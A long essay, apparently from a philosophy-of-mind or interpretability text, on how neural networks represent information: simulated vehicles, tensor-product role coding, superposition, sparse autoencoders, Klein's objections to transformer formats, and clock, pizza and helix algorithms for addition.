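A word processor could store the sentence "The column is 20 millimetres tall" as bits, just as the drawing program stores the height of its thermometer. But changing "20" to "30" in the sentence makes nothing else in the computer taller, whereas increasing the number in the drawing program makes the column on the screen longer, so that it reaches a different mark on the scale.

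A state simulates a vehicle only if the system's operations change the state as the vehicle would change, and later operations respond to the state as they would to the vehicle. A description need not meet either condition. Trenholme's *Analog Simulation* draws a related contrast between symbolic and analogue simulation, and analyses the analogue kind as a near-isomorphism between the causal structures of the simulating and simulated processes. A sentence about a column has no such causal structure, because nothing that happens to its letters corresponds to warming or cooling.

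The same numbers can therefore be a vehicle at one time and only a record at another. When researchers save a network's activation vectors to disk for later study, the file is only a record, because no part of the network responds to it. If they load one of those vectors into the running network in place of another, it becomes a vehicle again, because later layers use it.

A table of answers is harder to classify. Suppose the radio operator's code book had a second table that listed every pair of code words, with the one for the warmer temperature marked. She could then compare any two temperatures, as she could with two columns of mercury. The code words "heron" and "anchor" might then seem to have become virtual heights.

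Klein's idea is that a format provides guarantees. If one column is taller than a second, and the second is taller than a third, the first must be taller than the third. Arithmetic provides the same guarantee for stored heights, whatever numbers the program receives. A table doesn't, because it can contain any entries. A misprint could make "walnut" warmer than "anchor", "anchor" warmer than "heron" and "heron" warmer than "walnut". Even a correct table would need new entries for every new temperature.

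A simulation has to reproduce the guarantees that the vehicle's users rely on, so it can be partial. Kosslyn's array reproduces the neighbour relations of a real surface but does not guarantee that a program moving between two cells will pass through the cells in between. A trained network may provide a guarantee only for inputs like those it met in training. Whether it contains a certain kind of virtual vehicle is therefore partly a matter of degree, which researchers can investigate by trying unusual inputs.

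### Is a simulated vehicle a vehicle?

A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Likewise, a simulated column isn't tall, so it cannot represent a temperature by its height. On this view, activation vectors exist only as something the bits represent, and the chip's real vehicles are its voltages.

John Searle made the general form of this objection famous. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he distinguishes weak AI, the view that computers can simulate mental processes, from strong AI, the view that having a mind is nothing more than having a program. One can accept weak AI without accepting strong AI. Maley similarly holds in *Analog Computation and Representation* (2020) that saying a brain literally computes is a stronger claim than saying a computer can simulate it.

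The usual reply is that a simulation of information processing is itself information processing. If someone enters 7 + 1 into a simulated pocket calculator, it produces 8, which is a real answer to the sum. A simulated storm is different because wetness depends on water, while a sum doesn't depend on what the calculator is made of. We therefore need to know which of a vehicle's properties its function depends on. An attention head's output depends on the values in its vectors. Apart from rounding, the output would be the same on an analogue chip or on one that used Gray code, so the head doesn't need any particular physical vehicle.

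The reply has a limit, however, because simulation can supply the vehicle and the operations on it but not a connection to the thing represented. A simulated thermometer in a simulated harbour processes information, but it carries none about the air outside the building unless its column receives readings from a real sensor. A language model has such a connection to text, since it receives real text and its output depends on that text. How far its vectors also connect with the world beyond the text is a separate question, which would arise in the same way for an analogue chip.

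Searle's more radical objection applies to the bits as well as the vectors. He argues that 1s and 0s are not part of a machine's physics, because an observer assigns them, and that under some description even a wall could be running a word processor. Haugeland rejected this kind of argument in *Analog and Analog*. We have to specify the types and the procedures for writing and reading them before we can ask whether a device is digital, but whether a specification works depends on the device. A chip keeps its signals near 0 and 5 volts and detects them reliably, and describing a wall differently would not make it do the same.

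Müller takes a position between the two. He thinks a state belongs to a digital type because of its function, either for a person or in the system it is part of, so an observer does not merely assign digital states. But he also holds that a computer's operations concern numbers only for us and mean nothing to the machine. This is plausible for a pocket calculator, whose designers chose what its states would stand for, but less so for an activation vector. No one chose the role that the vector for "lake" plays in the network. Training shaped that role, and on teleosemantic accounts this can help determine what the vector represents.

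The case for virtual vehicles is therefore good when the question is how a network processes information. Some theories of consciousness also claim that the physical vehicles themselves matter. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie proposed in 1999 that conscious experience is identical with the brain's explicit representations, which they take to be stable patterns of activation across networks of neurons. A digital simulation may lack these physical patterns even if it computes every activation correctly. Marcus Arvan and Corey Maley argued in 2022 that if experience or its ingredients exist at the smallest physical scale, as some panpsychists believe, digital computers may be unable to combine them into coherent experience, because strings of 1s and 0s do not rise and fall with the quantities they represent. One reply is that the stored numbers do rise and fall with those quantities, and experience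 might depend on this organisation rather than on the underlying voltages. Both theories need a reason to think that only physical patterns or magnitudes can produce coherent experience, and evidence that the brain uses them is not enough.

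## Sentence structure and surplus features: vectors that simulate other vehicles

Bits on a chip implement activation vectors, and an activation vector may in turn simulate other vehicles. It might simulate the structure of a sentence, with every word in its grammatical position, or more units than it has numbers. These simulated parts aren't visible in the list of numbers, so anyone who claims they are there has to show that the network processes the vector as if it had them.

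### Who bit whom

Suppose a network represents "dog" by (2, 1) and "cat" by (1, 3). If it represents a sentence by adding its word vectors, "dog bites cat" and "cat bites dog" get the same sum, (3, 4) plus the vector for "bites".

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a solution to this problem in 1990. His method separates fillers, such as "dog" and "cat", from the roles they occupy, and represents both as vectors. For example, the role of biter could be (1, 1) and that of bitten (1, −1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is a table containing the product of each number in the filler with each number in the role. The sum of these tables represents the sentence.

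| Sentence | Biter | Bitten | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites cat | dog: rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) | cat: rows (1, −1) and (3, −3) | rows (3, 1) and (4, −2) |
| cat bites dog | cat: rows (1, 1) and (3, 3) | dog: rows (2, −2) and (1, −1) | rows (3, −1) and (4, 2) |

Multiplying the sum by the vector (½, ½) recovers the biter, because that vector's product with the biter role is 1 and its product with the bitten role is 0. For "dog bites cat", the first row gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and the second gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for "dog". For "cat bites dog", the same calculation gives (1, 3), the vector for "cat".

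In general, with fillers fᵢ and roles rᵢ,

V = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ, and V uⱼ = fⱼ,

provided that the product of rᵢ and uⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Such unbinding vectors uⱼ exist whenever no role is a weighted sum of the other roles. The running state of linear attention is also a sum of such tables, with values as fillers and keys as roles.

With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), each filler would occupy its own column. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the code then reduces to separate slots. With roles like (1, 1) and (1, −1), every number in the table helps to encode both animals. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes such a code as having no separable "registers" for the roles.

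### Parts that are present and parts that are recoverable

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that a dog bites a cat can also think that a cat bites a dog. They explained this by supposing that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together.

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways a representation can have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains its parts, as the written sentence "dog bites cat" contains the word "dog". Functional compositionality requires only that general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover them from it.

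Gödel numbering, a code from mathematical logic, is functional without being concatenative. If "dog" is 1 and "cat" is 3, a sentence can be encoded as 2 to the power of the biter times 3 to the power of the bitten. "Dog bites cat" becomes 2¹ × 3³ = 54, and "cat bites dog" becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Factorising the number recovers the animals, but the numeral "54" contains neither a 1 nor a 3. Smolensky's table works the same way, unless the roles give each filler its own column.

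Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in the same year that recoverable parts can't have the effects that real parts have. The word "dog" is on the page when someone writes "dog bites cat", so it can affect a reader. The vector (2, 1) is not among a network's states when it computes the rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). It would exist if something extracted it, but until then it has no effects, so it can't explain how the network behaves.

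A related worry is that the table can be decomposed in many ways. With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and with "fox" as (3, 4) and "hen" as (1, −2), the table for "dog bites cat" would also encode "fox bites hen". As with Newman's problem, we need to explain what makes one decomposition better than another.

The main reply is that an operation can respond to structure without first extracting the parts. If a network reverses the sign of the second column, the table for "dog bites cat" becomes the table for "cat bites dog". The same operation would swap any other pair of fillers, without computing a vector for either one. Smolensky (2012) generalises this in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, showing that a single linear transformation can compute any function in a certain class of operations on trees.

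Smolensky partly agrees with Fodor and McLaughlin, since he says that no algorithm over symbols describes how the network gets from input to output. But the parts may still explain something. The sign change swaps the animals only because the network uses the same two role vectors for every filler, and a list of the individual numbers would not show that regularity. The regularity also favours one decomposition over its rivals. If the reversed column led the network to answer questions about who bit whom as though the animals had changed places, the roles of biter and bitten, rather than the fox and the hen, would explain its answers.

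This reply does not answer a further objection from Fodor and McLaughlin. They wanted an explanation of why minds have to be systematic, but nothing about a neural network forces it to use the same role vectors for every filler. Whether trained networks do so anyway is an empirical question.

### Role codes in trained networks

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) found close tensor product approximations for recurrent networks trained to reproduce sequences. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extend the method to large language models. They choose a set of roles, then learn role and filler vectors so that a sum of their tensor products, after one linear transformation, comes as close as possible to the network's own vector. They then replace the network's vector with the approximation and check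 whether the network still gives the right answer.

In one test, ten recurrent networks had learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the approximation preserved the correct output for at least 99.98% of test lists in every network. Roles that counted only from the left did badly, although they are a sensible way to encode a list. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours also did worse, even though there are 729 of them and only 21 of the two-ended position roles, so the method's success is not explained merely by having more numbers to adjust.

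McCoy and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They approximated the vectors at every layer for all input that varied between problems. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points when they used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective modifying the object".

They also edited single parts of a sentence's representation. For "The spy helped the clever poet", they subtracted the vector for "clever" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "clever" as an adjective of the subject. The model should then respond as if the input were "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended response 90.3% of the time on average.

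A network could produce these results without combining fillers with roles if it had a separate, unrelated vector for every combination. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the approximation, such as C in third place. If the vector for "C in third place" were unrelated to the vectors for C in other places, then for a list with three letters in left-out positions, the approximation would have only a one in six chance of getting their order right. It did much better than chance for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were transformers that interleave the two ends of a list, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

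However, the networks themselves had trained on all the combinations, so the test only shows how they encode combinations they have already seen. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build systematic codes only for such combinations, citing a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. Fodor and McLaughlin could fairly object that this falls short of the guarantee of systematicity they asked for.

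The evidence also does not establish how the networks produce these codes. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that any network computes a tensor product, and the form they fit includes several other schemes for combining fillers with roles as special cases. Because the researchers choose the roles, a good approximation may contain more structure than the network does.

McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector at the full stop in a middle layer of GPT-OSS. The decoder reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real vectors and 96% from the approximations. They conclude that the model realises a symbolic structure with some noise, which the approximation removes. But the approximation is calculated from the sentence, so it could also be restoring details that the real vector had lost.

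### More features than dimensions

If a network needs three roles but has only two dimensions for them, no set of role vectors allows exact unbinding. The same problem arises for features, the contents a network encodes along directions, because a network may have far more features to represent than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Take three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

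w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others. The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's strength. To read a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with that feature's direction and replaces negative results with 0. This is a case of the toy model x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), as written in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), with the directions as the columns of W and b set to zero.

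| Strengths of the three features | Products | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the network filters it out completely. When two are active at full strength, both readings are half what they should be. A feature at half strength disappears if another is fully active. Three equally active features cancel out, so the network can't distinguish them from no features being active.

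Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of three features is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active in half of inputs, that figure rises to 50%. A space with many dimensions also has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere much less than directions 120 degrees apart.

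Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the networks represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, they represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% they represented all five in a pentagon. Other small networks could compute the absolute values of features in superposition.

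Elhage and colleagues suggested from these results that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On this view, the larger network would have one unit for each feature and no interference. They added that it was very unclear which of their findings generalise to real networks.

### Looking for the simulated units

The toy results came from a setting that encourages superposition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) compares the toy model to a model organism in biology and notes that it assumes features are directions. Later work has applied superposition more widely. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore that connects superposition with the regular way networks improve as they grow, and a 2026 paper on how correlations in the data shape the arrangement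 of features. Correlations change what counts as interference. If "beak" usually accompanies "feather", a weak reading of "beak" whenever "feather" is active is a reasonable guess and not just noise.

Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to find the features in real models. This network learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. If the model simulates a larger network, the directions should correspond to that network's units.

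Autoencoders can miss such units even when they reconstruct the vectors well. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a failure called absorption, in which a feature fails to activate even though its concept is clearly present. For example, a feature for birds might respond to most birds but not to herons, because the dictionary also has a feature for herons and training favors using one feature over two. Changing the dictionary size or the degree of sparsity does not solve this.

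The paper also reports recovered features that have no causal effect. Some arise when two real features point in opposite directions and the encoder passes on only positive values. Others arise in poor dictionaries when the autoencoder keeps only the few strongest activations.

An autoencoder may also divide a representation into the wrong units. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, studied sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. An autoencoder can use separate directions for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", which makes 159 features when the verbs are included. A tensor product code builds the same directions from 82 fillers (the occupations and verbs) and 3 roles.

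Zhang and McCoy constructed autoencoders from such a code and compared them with ordinary trained ones. For GPT-OSS, the trained autoencoder accounted for 98.97% of the variation in the vectors and the constructed one for 98.46%. They also scored how reliably a feature was more active when its word and role were present than when absent. In the sentence model ModernBERT, the constructed features scored 99.77% and the trained ones 72.52%, though the trained autoencoder had no information about which features to look for.

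Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a network simulates one set of units rather than another. The same problem arises with the ten features for Haiku's character count, because the boundary heads rotate the whole curve, and that rotation does not require ten separate units.

### Vehicle or description?

A recovered tree or feature counts as a virtual vehicle only if the network both changes it and responds to it accordingly; otherwise, it is only the analyst's description.

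The edits to GPT-OSS provide good evidence about later operations. When McCoy and colleagues moved "clever" from the poet to the spy, the model answered accordingly. The edits provide much less evidence about how the network changes the structure, because the researchers edited every vector that should contain the word, at all layers and all later positions. If the network were simulating the structure, it would have to make those changes itself.

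In a narrower version of the experiment, McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the word's own position. Replacing one word with another still worked nearly as well, but moving a word to a different role worked much less often. They take this to mean that structural information is spread across positions. A stricter test would move "clever" at a single early layer and edit nothing else. If the network simulates the structure, vectors at later layers and positions should then come to match the edited sentence.

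For features in superposition, the most informative test would use the interference between them. Suppose a researcher finds three directions 120 degrees apart in a real network, activates the first fully and the second at half strength, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If later layers read these directions as in the toy model, the network should behave as though only the first feature were present, at three-quarters strength. This specific error would be hard to explain without the simulated units. If the network instead responded correctly to both features, its later layers would not be reading the directions as the dictionary suggests.

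A simulated network must also have simulated connections. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* looks for them by dividing a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. In the toy model, each part should contain the weights for a single feature, and removing that part should barely affect the output when the feature is inactive. If the parts found in a large model passed this test, they would add to the evidence for a simulated network, which would then include more than a list of directions.

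The larger network is also hard to identify. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Nobody has built that network for a current language model, so we cannot compare its units with the recovered features. The interventions avoid this problem because they test only what the actual network does.

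By these standards, the role-and-filler structures in GPT-OSS are good candidates for virtual vehicles on the tasks researchers have tested, though the evidence about how the network transforms them is incomplete. Autoencoder features need to be judged one at a time, because a feature may be a vehicle if altering it changes the output in the expected way, but is only a description if altering it has no effect.

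### Are transformers limited to lists?

Klein would resist the idea that transformers simulate trees. He divides formats into three families: sublinear formats, such as sets, which have no order; linear formats, such as lists, which have exactly one order; and supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs, which have more structure than a list. He thinks cognitive science has shown that human language needs supralinear formats. He archived the paper in August 2025 as a draft he wasn't entirely happy with, but he stands by the general argument.

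Without information about position, a transformer in which every position can attend to every other cannot distinguish "cats eat fish and" from "fish eat cats and". If T is the transformer and P reorders the rows of its input X, then T(PX) = P T(X), so reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. Engineers add information about position to the vectors, but Klein counts this as extra content in a format that is still an unordered collection, like a bag of Scrabble tiles.

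Models that write text usually add a mask that prevents each position from attending to later ones. The mask creates an order, but it also stops later words from changing the vectors for earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, but its vectors are the same in both because the words that show which it is come later. Building a tree requires attaching later material to earlier material, and Klein doesn't see how a model could do this if the earlier vectors can't change. He concludes that the format is at most linear, and extends this conclusion to unmasked transformers because they otherwise work similarly.

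To explain how such a system could write so well, Klein uses 2022 work by Liu and colleagues on shortcuts to automata. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For instance, it might be in state A whenever the last symbol was 0 and in state B whenever it was 1. Given the input 0110, it goes through the states A, B, B, A in four steps. A parallel system can find all four states at once by replacing each 0 with A and each 1 with B.

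More complicated automata can also have shortcuts. According to the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a chain of very simple automata can emulate any finite automaton, and Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can often compute the states of such a chain in far fewer steps than the original automaton takes. An automaton's earlier states don't change when another symbol arrives, just as the mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions in a transformer. Klein suggests that a language model computes the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text, which would let it capture the text without processing language as people do. Chomsky's classic argument against finite automata concerned sentences of unlimited length, but a transformer handles only a limited stretch of text.

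The strongest objection is that the mask restricts when information can reach a vector, but not how much structure the vector can have. The vector for "fish" can't record that "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod", but the vector for "rod" can. Similarly, someone taking notes in ink can't change earlier drawings but can draw a complete new tree after every word. Klein concedes that this is possible if each position can carry the whole structure so far, but sees no obvious mechanism for it. Tensor products offer one, since Smolensky shows that vectors can encode trees and that linear transformations can operate on them. Softmax attention and the layers between attention steps can do more than linear transformations.

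McCoy and colleagues also have direct evidence that GPT-OSS responds to more than word order. They compared two edits that both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

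When the model had to put sentences like these into the present tense, each edit always worked on its own sentence and never on the other. If only linear position mattered, either edit would have worked on either sentence. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses. In the worst case, the wrong edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right ones.

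Klein could answer that a vector may represent a tree without having the format of one, just as a picture of a graph carries the same information as the graph but does not support the same operations. Some of the evidence supports this view. In all seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, roles based on word order fitted the vectors at full stops much better than roles based on syntax. The grammatical roles in GPT-OSS also came from a fixed list, whereas a tree format should allow phrases inside phrases without a new label for each position. Tensor products can be nested in this way, but the experiments did not test whether GPT-OSS nests them.

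Klein's argument from the architecture therefore does not rule out supralinear formats, but the experiments have not shown that models use one with the guarantees of a tree. A decisive test would fit role and filler vectors on sentences with one or two levels of embedding, apply the same operations again to build the vectors for a third level, and check whether the model uses them correctly.

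## Two ways of adding: what format explains

It is hard to test whether GPT-OSS has a tree format, partly because English grammar is complicated. Addition is simpler, and researchers have reverse-engineered several networks that do it. Some of these networks receive the same inputs and give the same correct answers but compute them differently. By comparing them, we can ask what a network's format explains that the content of its states doesn't.

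### Adding on a dial

Five hours after nine o'clock, a twelve-hour dial shows two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after division by 12. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 5 is 150 degrees from the top of the dial and 9 is 270 degrees. These angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock.

A network can represent an hour h by the point (cos 30h°, sin 30h°), which lies on a circle. The angle-sum identities then give the point for the sum of two angles:

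cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The point for 5 is (−0.87, 0.5) and the point for 9 is (0, −1). The first identity gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0 + 0.87 = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

To choose an answer, the network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each hour c, which equals cos(30° × (a + b − c)). The hour 2 scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87, and the hour 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The right answer leads by only 0.13, and on a dial with 113 positions it would lead by about 0.0015. Adding a second dial widens the lead. On this dial each hour takes up 150 degrees, so twelve hours make five full turns, and the neighbours of the right answer score −0.87. If the network adds the scores from both dials, the right answer gets 2 and no other hour gets more than 1.

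*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) reports this procedure in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network's embedding rows placed the numbers on five dials, each with a different frequency, meaning the number of full turns the 113 numbers make around it. Later parts of the network multiplied the coordinates as the identities require. A sum of five cosines, one for each dial, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

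In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this procedure the "clock" and found a second one, the "pizza", in networks that add modulo 59. The pizza procedure also starts with numbers on a circle, but instead of multiplying the two points' coordinates, it averages them, which gives the midpoint between the points. For 5 and 9 the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), in the direction of seven o'clock.

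| Problem | Answer | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 2 | one o'clock | 1 |
| 6 + 8 | 2 | seven o'clock | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 2 | seven o'clock | 0.50 |
| 4 + 10 | 2 | none | 0 |
| 3 + 9 | 12 | none | 0 |

When the answer is 2, the midpoint lies towards one o'clock or seven o'clock, unless it is at the centre. The network therefore has to treat opposite slices of the "pizza" alike, which it can do with absolute values. It can turn a midpoint (x, y) into a new point with coordinates |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For 5 and 9, these are about 0.18 and 0.35, which puts the new point at 63 degrees, closer to two o'clock than to any other hour.

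The procedure a network learned depended on its attention. Networks learned the clock with ordinary attention, and the pizza when the attention weights were fixed so that attention could only average the inputs. Between these two settings, some networks ran several procedures side by side.

### Same answers, different predictions

The clock and pizza networks both solve the task, and their states carry the same contents, namely two numbers and their sum. Someone who knew only this would expect them to behave alike.

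The table suggests a difference. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre, so the pizza procedure cannot tell 4 + 10 from 3 + 9. The clock procedure has no such difficulty. On a dial with 59 positions no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually closer together at another, so a pizza network can still get every answer right. But each dial's scores should be lower when the two numbers are far apart on it:

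clock score = cos(w(a + b − c));

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers.

Zhong and colleagues isolated each dial in a network with fixed attention. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in each dial's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. In the network with ordinary attention, the correct answer's score depended much less on the difference between the inputs. Knowing a network's format therefore lets us correctly predict which problems bring it closest to a mistake, even if it never makes one.

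The two procedures should also give different results under an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds 0.5 to the first coordinate of the point for 5 and subtracts 0.5 from the first coordinate of the point for 9. The midpoint doesn't move, so a pizza network should still answer 2. The clock's multiplications now give (0.68, 0.12), which is closest to twelve o'clock, so a clock network should answer 12.

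Zhong and colleagues ran a version of this test by measuring how each answer's score responds to very small changes in the first input's vector and in the second's. If a network uses only the average, the two responses must match. Their similarity, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention. The second figure is more informative, because fixing the attention weights largely guarantees a high similarity, while a network with ordinary attention could have learned to average but didn't have to.

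How a network generalises can show whether it uses dials or a look-up table, but not whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 113, and Nanda and colleagues trained a network on about 3,800 of them. A network that stored a separate answer for each pair would have no answer for the other 8,900 or so, whereas one that multiplies coordinates on a dial applies the same operation to every pair, so it should get new pairs right too.

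The network first memorised and later generalised. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe this pattern, called grokking, as an abrupt change after a long period of apparent rote learning. They write that it invites comparison with a "eureka" moment, and that a network's complexity often falls just as it begins to generalise, as if a simpler representation had replaced its stored examples.

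The change looks more gradual in Nanda and colleagues' measurements. They tracked how well the network would do with only its five key frequencies, and how well it would do without them. The network memorised its examples in roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data. The dials then developed steadily until about pass 9,400, but performance on new pairs remained poor because the memorised answers still interfered, so the outputs alone would not have revealed most of the change. Performance jumped only when training, which penalised large weights, removed those answers.

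In the trained network, removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made predictions worse, while removing all frequencies except those five made them better. Researchers who knew only that the network represents the sum could not have worked out which frequencies they could safely remove.

### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, where sums don't wrap around at 113. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered about 80%, 77% and 98% of the problems correctly.

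The researchers found that a number's activation vector is close to a point on a generalised helix. As the number increases, the point moves steadily along one direction and around four circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. Nine values therefore describe its position, one for the straight direction and two for each circle. Positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 correspond to the same remainders that a probe could read from embedding rows trained on six-digit addition.

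To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for a number in a prompt with the point for a different number on the fitted helix. This shifted the models' answers towards the sum for the new number. The helix worked better than a polynomial with the same number of terms, so having nine adjustable values does not fully explain the result. The helix also had strong effects in subtraction and some effect in multiplication and division. Such transfer is more likely if the format represents numbers in general than if it serves only addition.

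The helix also makes a prediction about mistakes. Suppose that a model compares the right answer with other numbers on all four dials, giving each dial equal weight and ignoring the straight direction. The similarities are the cosines of the angles between them:

| Answer wrong by | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
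| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

An answer wrong by ten scores almost as high as the right one, while an answer wrong by one scores far lower. On a single ruler, the answer wrong by one would score higher than the answer wrong by ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly ten.

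Errors of exactly ten fit the helix explanation well but don't prove it, because a child who adds in columns and forgets to carry the one will also be off by ten. Problems such as 21 + 34, where there is nothing to carry, can distinguish the two explanations. If the helix is responsible, errors of ten should occur there too.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that language models use the clock procedure, but this is also unclear. They found that the vectors for the inputs and for the sum lie on helices, and they identified parts of the model that help produce the sum's helix from those of the inputs. However, they could not isolate the exact operation that combines the inputs. Averaging the input vectors and then taking absolute values might also produce a helix for the sum.

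*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the same skill differently. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Some features on the second path work like entries in a table of single-digit sums. The two accounts may be compatible, because overlapping features and a curve can both describe the same vectors, as with the count of characters in a line. But looking up the sum of 6 and 9 is not obviously the same operation as rotating a dial for the last digit.

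### How many explanations fit?

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out a general way to check such proposals. The researcher writes down an algorithm, for example one that computes s = a + b modulo 12 and then names the hour s. An alignment specifies which part of the network's state corresponds to s. The researcher copies that part from a run on 5 + 9 into a run on 1 + 3. If the alignment is right, the network should now answer 2 instead of 4. The algorithm is a good abstraction of the network if every such swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

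Whether a network aligns with an algorithm depends on which alignments the researcher allows. Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if an alignment can be any function, one can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. They found perfect alignment on a language task even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. This is Newman's problem in a new setting, and it has the same kind of solution, restricting the mappings in advance. Researchers often allow only linear alignments, which rules out the worst cases but assumes that networks encode their variables linearly.

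Even ordinary standards may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". The networks were small enough to search exhaustively, and in a single network they found several parts that could each reproduce its behaviour, several interpretations of the same part, and several algorithms that passed the swapping test. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network.

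The clock and pizza algorithms may be less distinct than their names imply. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. In each, several dials with different frequencies narrow down the possible answers, and only the right answer scores well on nearly all of them. The paper relates this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which states when a set of remainders identifies a number.

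Even given these findings, an experiment can settle whether the clock or the pizza is right for a given network, because they make different predictions when a researcher shifts the two inputs in opposite directions. Zhong's and McCracken's groups can both be right, because they describe the networks in different amounts of detail. But the findings are a reason not to accept the first algorithm that fits. A claim about format is much stronger if the researchers have named a rival and found an intervention for which the two make different predictions.

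### One picture from two networks

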